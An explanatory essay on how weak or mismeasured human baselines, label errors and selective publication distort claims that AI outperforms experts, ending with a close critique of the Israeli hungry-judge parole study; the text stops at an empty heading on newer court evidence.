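# Mismeasured human baselines and claims that AI outperforms experts

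## What a human baseline is and how errors in it change a comparison

A human baseline is people's measured performance on a task, which researchers compare with an AI system's. For example, radiologists read a set of scans, or lawyers mark up a set of contracts, and someone counts how often they were right. The system then does the same work. A claim that the system "outperforms experts" compares two measurements, one of the system and one of the people.

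Claims that AI outperforms experts carry most weight in courts and clinics, where the case for letting software decide rests partly on how badly people decide now. The AI's performance is usually measured carefully, but the figure for human performance is often weaker because it may come from a handful of volunteers or from a psychology study whose effect proved smaller in later research. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 115 human baselines used in evaluations of large AI models and concluded that the usual methods are too loose and too poorly documented to support firm comparisons.

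A bad baseline leaves a claim of AI superiority unsupported, but the claim may still be true. The system's advantage may even be larger than its makers said, since a baseline can overstate human performance as easily as understate it.

### Four things a baseline has to specify

Two more terms are needed. The reference standard is whatever counts as the right answer when someone scores the people and the system. For a broken wrist it might be a later CT scan, the majority vote of three radiologists, or simply what the hospital wrote down at the time. The claimed advantage is the system's measured performance minus the human baseline. If a system is right on 91% of cases and people on 88%, the claimed advantage is 3 percentage points. (With error rates the subtraction runs the other way, people's errors minus the system's.)

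A figure for "human accuracy" means little unless the reader knows who was tested, on which task, under what conditions, and against what reference standard. In an invented example, a hospital takes 400 wrist X-rays, uses CT scans to determine which wrists were broken, and asks several groups of people to read the X-rays. An AI system reads the same X-rays and gets 91% right.

| Who reads the X-rays | Human accuracy | Claimed advantage of the system |
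|---|---|---|
| Trainees | 82% | +9 points |
| Specialists | 89% | +2 points |
| Specialists with the patient's records | 93% | −2 points |
| Two specialists reading together | 95% | −4 points |

The X-rays, the CT scans and the system are the same in every row. All four human figures are correct, and a press release could quote any of them as the performance of "doctors". The relevant figure depends on what the system would replace. If trainees read the X-rays alone at night, the top row applies. If two specialists already read each X-ray with the patient's notes open, beating a lone specialist without notes doesn't show that the system would improve on current practice.

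The task and the reference standard also affect the scores. If the hospital had chosen 400 films that its own staff had disagreed about, every group would have scored lower. A specialist who spotted a fracture that the original hospital report missed would have been marked wrong if the hospital had used those reports as the reference standard.

Recent AI evaluations define their human baselines in very different ways. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, recommends a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, working with the same instructions, response format and tools as the AI system. That sample suits a claim about general intelligence but not one about radiology. In *TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark of judgment in designing experiments, the baseline for each task is the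 best attempt by at least two experts. The organisers paid them to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand and barred them from using AI to design or interpret experiments. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI can build software agents for a simulated business user, two people attempted each task within a soft limit of four hours and could use an AI coding assistant. The AI system trailed the stronger of the two people on most tasks, but neither side was consistently ahead overall. The result of a comparison can depend on whether the baseline is the better person or the average one.

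Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, object that "human level" in most such comparisons depends on who was easy to recruit and which questions the benchmark contained. They propose a difficulty scale based on the whole world's population, where each step up reduces the number of people who could succeed by a constant factor. No one has tested the whole world, so they use language models to extrapolate from groups that have taken tests, such as schoolchildren in international surveys. This makes comparisons more uniform, but the human baseline becomes partly a language model's estimate.

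On some tasks, the reference standard is itself a matter of opinion. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, gave 117 people questions from nine benchmarks on subjects such as irony, moral permissibility and social support. On average, participants matched the official answer 69.7% of the time. It would be odd to call the rest human error. When judging whether a remark was supportive, participants agreed with the official label less often than chance, probably because the label writers saw things differently from most people.

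### Kinds of error, and kinds of evidence about error

Bias is error that goes in the same direction on average. A radiologist who diagnoses too many wrist fractures is biased, and collecting more readings from the same radiologist will not remove the bias. Noise is unwanted variation between judgments of the same case, as when two radiologists disagree about an X-ray or one radiologist reads it differently on Monday and on Friday. Averaging several independent judgments reduces noise but does not reduce a bias they share.

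Effect size is how large a difference is, measured for example in percentage points or as a correlation between 0 and 1. It is easy to confuse with statistical significance, which concerns whether a difference is detectable. By convention, a result is significant if one at least as large would occur less than 5% of the time when there is no real difference. In practice, the estimate has to be at least about twice its standard error, which is the typical amount by which it would miss the truth if researchers repeated the study many times. Significance also depends on the size of the study, so a trivial difference can be significant in a huge study and a large one may not be in a small study.

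Replication means testing an earlier finding again with new data. The new test may confirm the finding, show a smaller effect or fail to detect one. A single failure does not prove the original wrong, since the new study can miss a real effect by chance or differ from the old one in a way nobody noticed.

Publication bias is the tendency for significant results to be published more often than inconclusive ones. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, collected all 3,066 results they could identify in 200 papers and estimated that 2,747 of them (about 90%) were significant. Studies of the size that social scientists usually run would not produce significant results that often if all results were published.

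### How selective publication inflates a human deficit

Suppose a simple formula is right on 87% of cases and people are right on 85%, a true difference of 2 points. If a research team tests the formula on about 600 cases and people on another 600, random sampling gives the estimated difference a standard error of about 2 points.

For significance the estimate has to reach 1.96 standard errors, which here is 3.9 points. So an accurate estimate, one of 2 points, can never be significant in a study of this size. Only an estimate of nearly double the truth gets through. Writing Z for a standard normal variable, the chance of that is

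Pr(Z > 0.96) + Pr(Z < −2.96) ≈ 0.17,

or about one study in six. (The second term covers the rare study that finds people significantly *better*.) The significant estimates average about 5 points in size, two and a half times the truth. If the other five teams in six leave their results in a drawer, a reader of the journals will find a consistent literature in which people trail the formula by 5 points. Every published study in it could be honest and competently run.

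Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call this a Type M error, M for magnitude. They define the exaggeration ratio as the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true effect. They also describe a Type S error, S for sign, in which a significant estimate has the wrong sign. In the example, this happens in fewer than 1% of significant results. Both errors depend on power, the probability that a study detects a real effect. At 80% power, the exaggeration ratio is only 1.12. Exaggeration becomes a problem when power is below about 50%, and the study of people and formula has 17% power. The team would need about 4,700 cases on each side to reach 80%.

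Whether a study is small therefore depends on the size of the effect. One of Gelman and Carlin's examples is a survey of 2,972 people in which the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely to have daughters than other parents. Earlier research on sex ratios suggested that the true difference was well under 1 point. Even if it were a full point, a statistically significant result from a survey of that size would overstate it about eightfold on average and would have a 19% chance of being in the wrong direction.

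The calculation's obvious weakness is that it requires the true effect, which nobody knows. Gelman and Carlin insist that this figure come from outside evidence, never from the study under examination. Gelman (2016), in *More on my paper with John Carlin on Type M and Type S errors*, added that these were tools to recommend to others more than ones Gelman would typically use, because they still sort results by significance. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, found that surprising, given how firmly the original paper recommends them. The dispute matters little here. The arithmetic correctly describes what a significance filter does, but it does not show how much any one published finding is inflated.

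*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) repeated 100 studies that three psychology journals had published in 2008, using the original materials where they were available and samples large enough to give an average power of 92%. In total, 97% of the original studies had reported significant results, compared with 36% of the replications. The average effect, expressed as a correlation, fell from 0.403 to 0.197. Results held up about half the time in cognitive psychology and about a quarter of the time in social psychology.

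Larger projects have since found much the same. Tyner and colleagues tested 274 claims from 164 papers, published between 2009 and 2018 across economics, education, political science, sociology, business and psychology. They found that 49% of the papers replicated, and the median correlation fell from 0.25 in the originals to 0.10 in the replications. They point out that some decline was bound to occur because they repeated only positive results, and results selected for being high tend to be lower the second time. This selection explains part of the decline, but it doesn't make the original figures accurate. In *Evaluation of replication success*, López-Nicolás (2026) reanalysed the data with methods that combine each original with its replication and correct for bias in the original. The combined estimates were substantially closer to the replications. López-Nicolás also warns that one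 original and one replication of typical size often provide too little information to determine whether an effect is real.

A fair starting guess is that a striking effect from a single modest study in these fields is at most about half as large as published. This applies directly to findings such as "people decide worse when such-and-such happens". It applies less directly to an error rate, such as "15% of diagnoses are wrong", because no one tests whether such a rate differs from zero before publishing it. But a writer who picks the highest of several published rates introduces a similar bias. Selecting for striking results would instead inflate experts' skill in a field where the exciting finding is how good they are.

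### When the answer key is wrong

Even a large and fully published study can mismeasure people if the reference standard contains mistakes. Take a yes-or-no task, an expert who is truly right 95% of the time, and a set of labels of which 8% are wrong, at random as far as the expert is concerned. The expert gets a mark for being right where the label is right, and also for being wrong where the label is wrong:

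0.95 × 0.92 + 0.05 × 0.08 = 0.878.

The expert scores about 88%, so a 5% error rate is measured as 12%. Someone who never made a mistake would score 92%.

If label errors are random and unrelated to either competitor's mistakes, they lower both scores and multiply the gap between them by a constant (here 0.84, or one minus twice the share of wrong labels), so the better competitor stays ahead. The order can flip only if one competitor tends to give the same wrong answers as the labels.

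A system trained on labels from the same source as the test labels can easily learn their errors. Suppose the labellers tended to mistake a harmless shadow for a fracture. Because these errors follow a pattern, a system trained on thousands of their labels will learn to make them too. In a test of 1,000 cases with 80 wrong labels, the result could look like this.

| | Right on the 920 correctly labelled cases | Agrees with the wrong label on the other 80 | Score | True accuracy |
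|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 874 | 4 | 87.8% | 95% |
| System | 880 | 60 | 94.0% | 90% |

The system's measured score is 6 points higher than the expert's, but with correct labels it would be 5 points lower. The labellers wrongly marked the shadow as harmful, so the expert loses points for recognising that it is harmless, and the system gains points for repeating the labellers' mistake.

Some systems learn labels closely enough to reproduce their errors. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, checked all 400,000 pages of a standard benchmark of scanned documents labelled by type, such as letter or invoice, and found about 10.5% of the labels wrong. The best reported score on that benchmark is 98.8%. If the test pages have wrong labels at the same rate as the rest, a model with that score must agree with nearly nine in ten of the wrong labels, and its true accuracy cannot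 be much above 91%. Learning the labellers' habits may not fully explain this agreement, since about 35% of the test pages have a near-copy in the training set, and a model could remember the copy's label.

Wrong labels can also hide a system's ability. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) presents new labels for ImageNet, the best-known image recognition collection, to replace a set in which about 12% were incorrect. With the new labels, accuracy rose by 5 to 6 points for general-purpose multimodal models but by at most 1.2 points for conventional supervised ones. That is roughly what one would expect if the supervised models had already been getting credit for matching the old labels' quirks, although the new scoring is also more lenient because it accepts any correct label for a picture with several objects. The pattern is clearer in *English Word Sense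 Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), which studies tests where a program picks the intended meaning of a word. Reviewers corrected 211 labels, and on those items GPT-5.5 gained 190 marks and lost 5.

Corrections of this sort often change scores more than rankings. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports that, on images earlier models had failed on, more lenient scoring raised the best model's accuracy by 10.5 points but barely changed the order of the models. This is somewhat reassuring for anyone choosing between two models, but it helps less in comparing a model with people, because the people did not train on the labels.

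Researchers can sometimes support a claim that AI outperforms humans without knowing the true answers. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) estimates an upper limit on human accuracy from how often labellers agree with one another. If one labeller being right never makes another less likely to be right, the labellers' average accuracy cannot exceed the square root of their average agreement. In a large pool whose members agree on 81% of items, the average member is therefore right at most 90% of the time. The paper uses the system's rate of agreement with the labellers' combined verdict as a lower limit on the system's accuracy. A system that matches the verdict on 93% of items would then be more accurate than the average labeller. Xu and colleagues concluded that several language models of the time probably were, on tasks such as judging whether a review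 is favourable.

The lower limit is valid only if, when the combined verdict is wrong, the system is more likely to give the right answer than to repeat the mistake. The system in the table repeats the mistake in 60 of 80 cases, so the method would wrongly certify it. Also, if the labellers were crowd workers, "better than the average labeller" is a weaker claim than a headline about "experts".

### Break-even

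Errors in the human baseline and in the system's test result can together reverse a comparison. Suppose a system errs on 8% of cases in testing and people are said to err on 15%. The claimed advantage is 7 points, which could be advertised as cutting errors nearly in half. If the human figure is really 9% and the system does 3 points worse in real use than in the test, the system errs on 11% of cases, 2 points more than people.

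| | People err on 15% | People err on 9% |
|---|---|---|
| System errs on 8%, as in testing | 7 points better than people | 1 point better |
| System errs on 11%, in real use | 4 points better | 2 points worse |

Using the brochure's figures, the system would make 700 fewer errors than the humans over 10,000 cases. If only the human figure is corrected, it would make 100 fewer, and if both figures are corrected, it would make 200 more. Checking only one figure can mislead because either correction alone still leaves the system ahead.

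Both corrections are plausible. If about 7% of labels are wrong at random, a true human error rate of 9% looks like 15%. This distorts the comparison if the system's error rate is not inflated in the same way, either because the system has learned the labels' mistakes or because it was scored on a cleaner test. For the 3-point correction, Larson and Leach found that models trained on their document collection lost 3 to 4 points on documents from other sources when they worked from the text, and 16 to 28 points when they worked from the image alone.

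The 1-point advantage is also too small for most studies to detect. With 600 cases on each side, its standard error would be about 1.6 points. A study would need roughly 12,000 cases per side to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

The same calculation can favour the system. If the 9% came from rested specialists in a quiet room, and the people who do the work at three in the morning err on 15% of cases, then the 9% understates the error rate in practice, and the system is ahead even after losing its 3 points. A hospital can decide without knowing the exact human error rate. If it expects the system to err on 11% of the hospital's cases, it needs good evidence that its own staff err on more than 11% under normal working conditions.

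## The argument from human error to AI deployment

A hospital that knows both error rates still has to decide whether to use the system. Advocates of AI in courts and clinics often go straight to that decision from evidence of human error. Written out in full, their argument has five premises:

1. Experts err at a known rate.
2. The system errs less on the same task.
3. The comparison counts and weights both sides' errors alike.
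4. The system's advantage holds in real use.
5. No cheaper remedy for the human error exists.

The conclusion is that the system should make the decision, or at least advise the person who makes it.

A study of human error alone can support the first premise but not the next three. It may bear on the fifth, though often by suggesting a cheaper remedy than AI. For example, if judges really became harsher as lunch approached, courts could schedule lunch earlier.

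### What each premise needs

The first premise requires an error rate for the particular decision that the system would take over. In *The A.I. Will See You Now*, a summary of the book *Dr Bot*, Blease starts instead from the claim that medical error kills over a quarter of a million Americans a year. By Blease's account, misdiagnosis causes about a third of those deaths, so even a perfect diagnostic system would not address the other two-thirds. A death toll also has no denominator, so it doesn't show how often doctors misdiagnose a given kind of patient.

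Supporting the second premise requires testing people and the system on the same cases, not just listing human weaknesses. Blease points out that bots do not suffer from "low blood sugar", but that doesn't show that they make accurate diagnoses. Blease also cites a direct comparison in which a chatbot outperformed doctors and identified 90% of rare diseases within eight suggestions, though that figure represents nine of only ten cases.

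The third premise involves a value judgment. Suppose judges and an AI system each decide whether to detain the same 1,000 defendants before trial, and (unrealistically) that someone can tell which decisions were mistakes.

| | Detained needlessly | Released, then offended | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| System | 60 | 110 | 170 |

The system makes 30 fewer errors. But if releasing someone who offends is *w* times as bad as detaining someone needlessly, the judges' errors add up to 120 + 80*w* and the system's to 60 + 110*w*, so the system does less harm only if *w* is below 2. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) point out that the cutoff for "high risk" is a normative choice, and that a strict judge may prefer one kind of mistake to the other. Judges also consider deterrence and just punishment when sentencing,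 so a sentence that looks like a bad prediction may have had another purpose.

Human and AI errors can also harm different people. The Law Society of Ireland's *Judge Dread?* describes an experiment with appeal cases on which real judges had disagreed. Four language models of varying quality argued the two sides, and other models acted as judges, over 24,000 runs. According to Scottish Legal News' *Study*, the quality of the advocacy swayed every major model tested. A hungry judge would harm whoever came up before lunch, while an easily persuaded judge harms whoever has the worse lawyer, often the poorer side. Good advocates sway human judges too, so a fair comparison would have to measure how much advocacy affects both humans and models.

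Testing the fourth premise requires a trial under working conditions, because a system that would do well on its own may achieve little as an adviser. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the first randomised field trial of algorithmic risk scores for judges, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges who received a score followed its recommendation about 70% of the time, but their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who received none. Courts do not always look for such evidence. *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"* (Jones, 2026) reports on a review which found that the justice system measures AI by operational efficiency and not by whether it helps people with their legal problems.

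The fifth premise needs a list of alternatives and their costs. For courts the list might include sentencing guidelines, and for hospitals a second reader or shorter shifts. It might also include other uses of AI. Bell, Hong and colleagues propose using machine learning to analyse officials' past decisions and help people spot possible injustices, rather than to predict what defendants will do.

### The hungry judge as a case for AI

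In 2011 three researchers reported that Israeli judges granted about 65% of prisoners' requests for early release just after a meal break and almost none just before the next one. Critics have since offered explanations other than hunger, such as the order of the cases. *Beware the Lure of Narratives* (Chatziathanasiou, 2022) examines how the study is used in writing on AI and law, where references to it are so common that Chatziathanasiou calls them part of an "AI lore".

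The article's footnotes list eight scholarly works, four policy papers and two opinion pieces that refer to hungry judges. The policy papers include a report on the New Zealand government's use of AI and a working paper from the European Commission's research centre. Another footnote names two works that do mention the critics. These are examples, not a systematic count, so they cannot show what share of the literature relies on the study.

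Chatziathanasiou's main example is *Let Computers Be the Judge*, a 2017 essay by the economist Jennifer Doleac. Critics of risk-assessment software had warned that it might be biased. Doleac replied that "humans are biased" too, and that judges' decisions depend on whether they are hungry and whether their local football team won that weekend. Bias in software is a weak objection if judges are more biased, but the effects of hunger and football are evidence only that judges are biased, not that they are more biased than software.

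Doleac later helped to test the fourth. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges in Virginia often overrode a sentencing tool and that its influence declined over time. In their simulation, always following the tool would have shortened sentences and put fewer people in prison, but reoffending would have risen slightly.

Some writers now acknowledge criticism of the parole study but still use it as an example. Above the Law's *AI Judges, Federal Reserve Droids* (2023) concedes that early research may have overstated the effect, then adds that computers don't get hungry. Inforrm's *I would rather be judged by a robot* (2026) makes the same joke. It is the edited text of a speech for a debate among media lawyers, and a note warns that the views may not be the speaker's own. An endnote calls the study contested and cites two critiques, but the speech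 still ends with human judges delivering justice "worse after lunch". In legal scholarship, *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites the study in a footnote and directs readers to its critics. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) opens with the 65% figure without a caveat, then suggests that AI could flag biased rulings.

Chatziathanasiou calls the danger "problem gerrymandering": selecting the facts that make up a problem so that a favoured solution looks right, much as gerrymandering draws electoral boundaries so that a favoured party wins. A machine is an almost perfect solution if the trouble with judges is hunger. But critics of the parole study found that prisoners without lawyers do worse, and the obvious solution to that is more lawyers. Chatziathanasiou does not claim that everyone who cites the study does this deliberately.

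Chatziathanasiou alleges two harms. First, policymakers misdescribe the problem and choose the wrong remedy. If Israeli legislators had handed these decisions to an algorithm because of the study, Chatziathanasiou argues, they would have created new risks without fixing an existing problem. Second, courts lose public trust, which they need to stay independent. In 2018 the far-right party Alternative für Deutschland used the study in a Facebook post to suggest putting judges on a diet to cure "cuddle justice".

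The first harm follows from the argument's structure, because it is hard to judge any remedy for human error when the account of that error is false. There is less evidence for the second harm, a loss of trust in judges. One Facebook post shows that a party could exploit the study, but it doesn't show that anyone's trust fell. Some loss of trust would also have been reasonable if the finding had been correct.

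Chatziathanasiou proposes asking whether a finding is consolidated before using it to justify a legal reform. Consolidation can come from replication, from a meta-analysis (which pools the results of several studies), or from the growth of a field whose members check one another's work. A single study may still alert lawyers to a possible problem. Legal scholars should judge how much consolidation a particular reform requires.

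This is a sensible test, given how much published effects tend to shrink when other researchers repeat the studies. But it covers only part of the argument, because even a well-replicated finding that judges err would not show that software errs less. The test also favours existing practice if only reformers have to pass it, and existing practice may never have been tested.

### Comparing AI with present practice

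A common objection to using AI in courts and clinics is that it makes mistakes, some of them serious. In a 2026 New York Times opinion piece, *Stop Worrying, and Let A.I. Help Save Your Life*, the physician Robert Wachter answers with an old saying: "Don't compare me to the Almighty, compare me to the alternative." Wachter writes that the alternative in health care fails too many patients and costs too much. Blease similarly complains of "selective amnesia" about the systems people already rely on.

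The reply is correct, because a machine's failure to meet a standard is no reason to prefer doctors if no doctor could meet it either. But the reply depends on a good measurement of how doctors perform, so a weak human baseline damages it badly. Wachter also does not take it to justify every use of AI. Wachter checks AI answers carefully before acting on them, because they are occasionally "just plain wrong", and wants close vetting of AI that acts without a clinician or runs inside devices such as insulin pumps.

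Delays also harm people. The Inforrm speech cites a backlog of 80,000 cases in the Crown Court, which tries serious crimes in England and Wales, with some defendants and complainants waiting three to five years for trial. A system that was much faster than judges could be an improvement even if it was only about as accurate. It would still have to address the cause of the backlog, which may not be the speed of judges, since a Crown Court trial also needs a jury, lawyers and witnesses.

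Discrediting one study does not show that judges are reliable. Chatziathanasiou says so, and accepts that computer aids may be socially useful. The economists Ludwig and Mullainathan begin their case against the present justice system with its inconsistent judgments, mistaken predictions and unequal effects, none of which depends on the claimed effect of lunch on rulings. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite studies of asylum and immigration cases in which judges' decisions differed enormously even though courts had assigned the cases at random. Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician better known for criticising algorithms, conceded in *The one great thing about unfair algorithms* (2016) that an unfair algorithm may still be an improvement because its unfairness can be measured. Her example was a company that bought defaulted mortgages and sued 210 homeowners, betting that some of the cases would go to favourable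 judges, and won about half of them.

In *Bias in Adjudication and the Promise of AI*, Peluso Lopes (2025) objects that comparing biases leaves out how a court reaches its decision. Research on procedural justice suggests that people accept even unfavourable rulings more readily if they had a chance to be heard and felt that the authority treated them with respect. A system that makes fewer errors could still be worse in these respects. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) report two experiments in which 7,651 participants rated decisions by an algorithm as less fair than decisions by a human. Overall, the gap disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and had the final say, even if the review was minimal, although among Black liberals the gap only narrowed. The objection therefore has some support, but perceived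 fairness is a poor guide to whether a human is really checking the algorithm's recommendations.

### A small advantage and a false study

Suppose a group of hospitals reads 50,000 scans a year. Its staff err on 11% of them, and an AI system would err on 10% in real use. The system would therefore prevent 500 errors a year. Its makers do not know the 11% figure, so they cite a famous study, since discredited, in which people erred on 20% of scans. If that figure applied to the hospitals' staff, the system would prevent 5,000 errors a year.

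A critic who shows that the study is flawed has refuted the makers' argument. But the system would still prevent 500 errors a year, so if it were cheap and nothing better were available, rejecting it because of the study would be a mistake.

The false figure for human error would also distort later decisions. If the system costs £2 million a year, the hospitals think they are paying £400 for each error prevented when they are paying £4,000. Because they believe the lower figure, they may never consider a second reader, who might prevent more errors for the same money. They also think they have a safety margin of 10 points when they have 1.

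The false figure also affects whether to wait for a trial. Suppose the hospitals do not know whether the system will perform as promised or 3 points worse, which would put it 2 points behind their staff. They could find out through a one-year trial, or install the system now and find out by the end of the year. Waiting would lead to 500 more errors if the system is good and 1,000 fewer if it is bad, so they should wait if they think the chance of a bad system is above one in three. Trying it on a small share of the scans would reduce the errors risked by either choice. With the false 20% figure, waiting never looks worthwhile, because even the bad system appears to prevent 3,500 errors a year.

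## The hungry-judge study and the evidence on decision fatigue

The claim that judges rule more harshly when hungry rests on one set of parole hearings. In *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) analysed 1,112 rulings that eight Israeli judges made on 50 days over ten months. The judges averaged more than 22 years of experience, and their two parole boards handled about 40% of the country's parole requests. Of the rulings, 78% concerned parole itself, and the rest concerned smaller requests, such as the removal of a tracking device.

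A judge heard between 14 and 35 cases a day and spent about six minutes on each. Two food breaks, a late-morning snack and lunch, split the day into three sessions. Prisoners won about 65% of cases at the start of a session, almost none at the end, and about 65% again after the break. All eight judges were more lenient early in a session than late. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for the prisoner's crime, time served, previous prison terms and access to a rehabilitation programme.

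Danziger and colleagues suggested that repeated decisions had tired the judges, and that tired judges take the easier option of leaving things as they are. Refusals did look easier, since they took 5.2 minutes on average, compared with 7.4 for favourable rulings, and their written verdicts were about half as long. But the researchers acknowledged that they hadn't measured the judges' mental state, and they couldn't separate the effects of food and rest because every break was a meal break. When they analysed the number of cases and the minutes elapsed together, only the number of cases mattered. This suggests that making decisions, rather than hunger, was the cause, but the evidence is weak because the number of cases and the time elapsed rise together.

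The researchers report in their supplement that the drop is around 45 points instead of 65 if one counts only the first 80% of cases in each session. The near-zero rates come from the ends of sessions, where fewer cases remain. Almost half of the "rejections" in the famous graph were postponements, typically for about a month, which harm a prisoner less than outright refusals. Over the whole data set, judges granted 36% of requests, postponed 31% and refused 33%.

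### Why the order of the cases matters

Prisoners were not randomly assigned places in the queue, so the comparison is valid only if those who came late in a session had cases as strong, on average, as those who came early.

Suppose a judge never tires and always grants 60% of requests from prisoners with strong cases and 10% from prisoners with weak ones. If each session starts with the strong cases and ends with the weak ones, the success rate falls from 60% to 10% during the session and recovers after the break. A graph of the rulings in order would look much the same as one produced by fatigue.

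Danziger and colleagues gave several reasons for thinking the order of cases was arbitrary. The judge chose when to take a break, and a clerk supplied the details of a case only when the prisoner appeared. With rare exceptions, the order depended on when the prisoner's attorney arrived. Attorneys could not follow the hearings from the room where they waited, and they left by a different door. None of 23 surveyed attorneys mentioned case order as an influence on rulings, and none of 16 board members picked the true pattern from three descriptions. Prisoners heard at the start and end of sessions also had similar records. For example, they had been to prison an average of 1.91 and 1.95 times, respectively, and about 98% of each group had a rehabilitation programme in place.

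These checks cover only what was in the files. In Scientific American's *Hungry Judges Dispense Rough Justice* (2011), Jeffrey Rachlinski, who studies judges' decisions at Cornell, found the result too neat to be plausible and suspected that the judges had ordered their cases without the researchers' knowledge. Levav replied that the secretary of the proceedings had confirmed the order was arbitrary.

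Later that year, Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) reported in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions* on interviews with three attorneys, a parole judge and five officials. They learned that the board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break. Within a session, prisoners without a lawyer usually went last. In their data, these prisoners made up about a third of cases and succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners with a lawyer. This order could explain both the fall and the recovery in success rates, because the next prison's cases would again begin with prisoners who had lawyers.

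However, legal representation alone could not explain a fall of 65 percentage points. Even if every prisoner with a lawyer had gone before every prisoner without one, the success rate would have dropped only from 35% to 15%. The order among represented prisoners might also have contributed to the fall, since a lawyer with several clients could choose which of them went first.

Danziger and colleagues replied that the downward trend remained when they controlled for representation. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, points out that they did not report whether the trend was still as large, and thinks that unlikely. Glöckner adds that controlling for a factor measured in rough categories, such as the severity of an offence, may not remove all of its influence. The reply does show that representation does not explain the whole trend. But the original study described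 the order of the queue in terms of when attorneys arrived, and did not explain how prisoners without an attorney got their places. The critics' interviews suggest how those places were assigned, which matters for interpreting the trend.

### Whether fatigue could be this powerful

Lakens objected on different grounds in a 2017 blog post, arguing that the effect is too large to be psychological. A common measure of effect size is *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread within a group. By convention, 0.8 counts as large. Glöckner had calculated that a drop in favourable rulings from 65% to 5% corresponds to a *d* of 1.96.

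Lakens notes that 21-year-old Dutch men are about 13 centimetres taller than Dutch women of the same age, which is also a *d* of about 2. If hunger affected the mind that much, people would have noticed without a study, schools would not teach just before lunch, and driving at that hour would be illegal. A review of published effects in social psychology found few nearly as large, and those were nearly true by definition. One was that juries tend to return the verdict most jurors favoured at the outset, with a *d* of 1.62. Lakens concluded that the hungry-judge finding should be dismissed unless someone could explain what might cause such a large effect.

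This argument is strong against fatigue as the only cause, but weaker against the pattern itself. Scheduling can easily produce a *d* of 2 because it sorts the cases directly, without relying on a psychological effect. The effect size also depends on how much of the session one includes. The drop from 65% to about 20% over the first 80% of cases converts to a *d* of about 1.1, which is still very large for a psychological effect.

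### An unbiased judge who watches the clock

Glöckner tried to supply an explanation that needs no fatigue. Favourable rulings take longer than unfavourable ones, a fact that Danziger and colleagues had used as evidence that refusing is easier. Glöckner asked what it would do to the data if judges simply disliked starting a long case just before a break, and simulated a judge who makes no mistakes:

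1. The program creates 10,000 cases in random order. In 36% of them the right ruling is favourable, as in the real data.
2. Each case gets a length. Favourable cases average 7.37 minutes and unfavourable ones 5.21, with random variation around each average (a standard deviation of 2 minutes).
3. The judge works through the queue in sessions of 60 minutes, and starts a case only if it will finish in time.
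4. When the next case is too long, the session ends, and that case becomes the first of the next session.
5. The program then calculates the share of favourable rulings at each place in a session.

The order is random and every ruling is correct, so any decline is a statistical artefact.

Suppose 5 minutes remain and there are 1,000 cases that could come next, 360 favourable and 640 unfavourable. Only 12% of the favourable cases are short enough to fit, which is 43 cases. Of the unfavourable ones 46% fit, or 294. If the judge starts another case, the chance that it is favourable is therefore

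43 / (43 + 294) ≈ 13%,

compared with 36% in the queue as a whole. The judge hasn't become any harsher. Favourable cases are just more likely to have to wait. Of the 663 cases that do not fit, 317 are favourable, or 48%, and since one of these opens the next session, the success rate jumps after the break.

Sessions also contain different numbers of cases. The ninth case might be the last in one session and in the middle of another, so the decline starts well before the longest sessions end.

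The strength of the artefact depends on the distribution of case lengths. Glöckner ran a second version with a skewed distribution, which is more realistic because most cases are short and a few are very long. The table shows the same calculation for both versions.

| Minutes left | Favourable share of cases started, symmetrical lengths | Favourable share of cases started, skewed lengths |
|---|---|---|
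| 15 | 36% | 34% |
| 10 | 34% | 32% |
| 5 | 13% | 28% |
| 3 | 6% | 26% |

With skewed lengths, many favourable cases are short enough to finish before lunch, and the share of favourable rulings never falls below about 25%, however little time remains. Glöckner reports that skewed and symmetrical lengths led to similar conclusions, and both produce a decline, but only symmetrical lengths bring the expected rate close to zero. With skewed lengths, a rate near zero late in a session would have to come from chance in a small number of cases.

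The simulated judge also has to guess how long a case will take before hearing it. A rough guess is enough, which the judge might base on a thick file or the presence of a lawyer, without foreseeing the ruling. Danziger and colleagues maintain that judges knew nothing about the next case, so Glöckner also simulated a judge without foresight, who stops once a case has run past the time limit. In that version the decline disappears if all the data are kept. However, Danziger and colleagues' graph omits the last 5% of the data from each session, to avoid very small samples. This trimming tends to remove the case that overruns, which is more likely to be long and therefore more likely to be favourable. With the trimming, and a slight tendency for similar rulings to follow each other, the artefact returns as a drop of about 15 points.

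Glöckner estimates that time management could account for between 15 and 45 percentage points of the original drop, depending on how much judges could foresee. The upper figure looks too high given the skewed version. Glöckner also acknowledges that simulated sessions start at about 45% favourable, rather than the observed 65%. The high success rate first thing in the morning is especially hard to explain this way, since the board would seldom carry a postponed case over to another day and another panel.

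Glöckner could not test the explanation on the real hearings because the people who gave Danziger and colleagues access to the data did not allow them to share it.

### Newer evidence from courts

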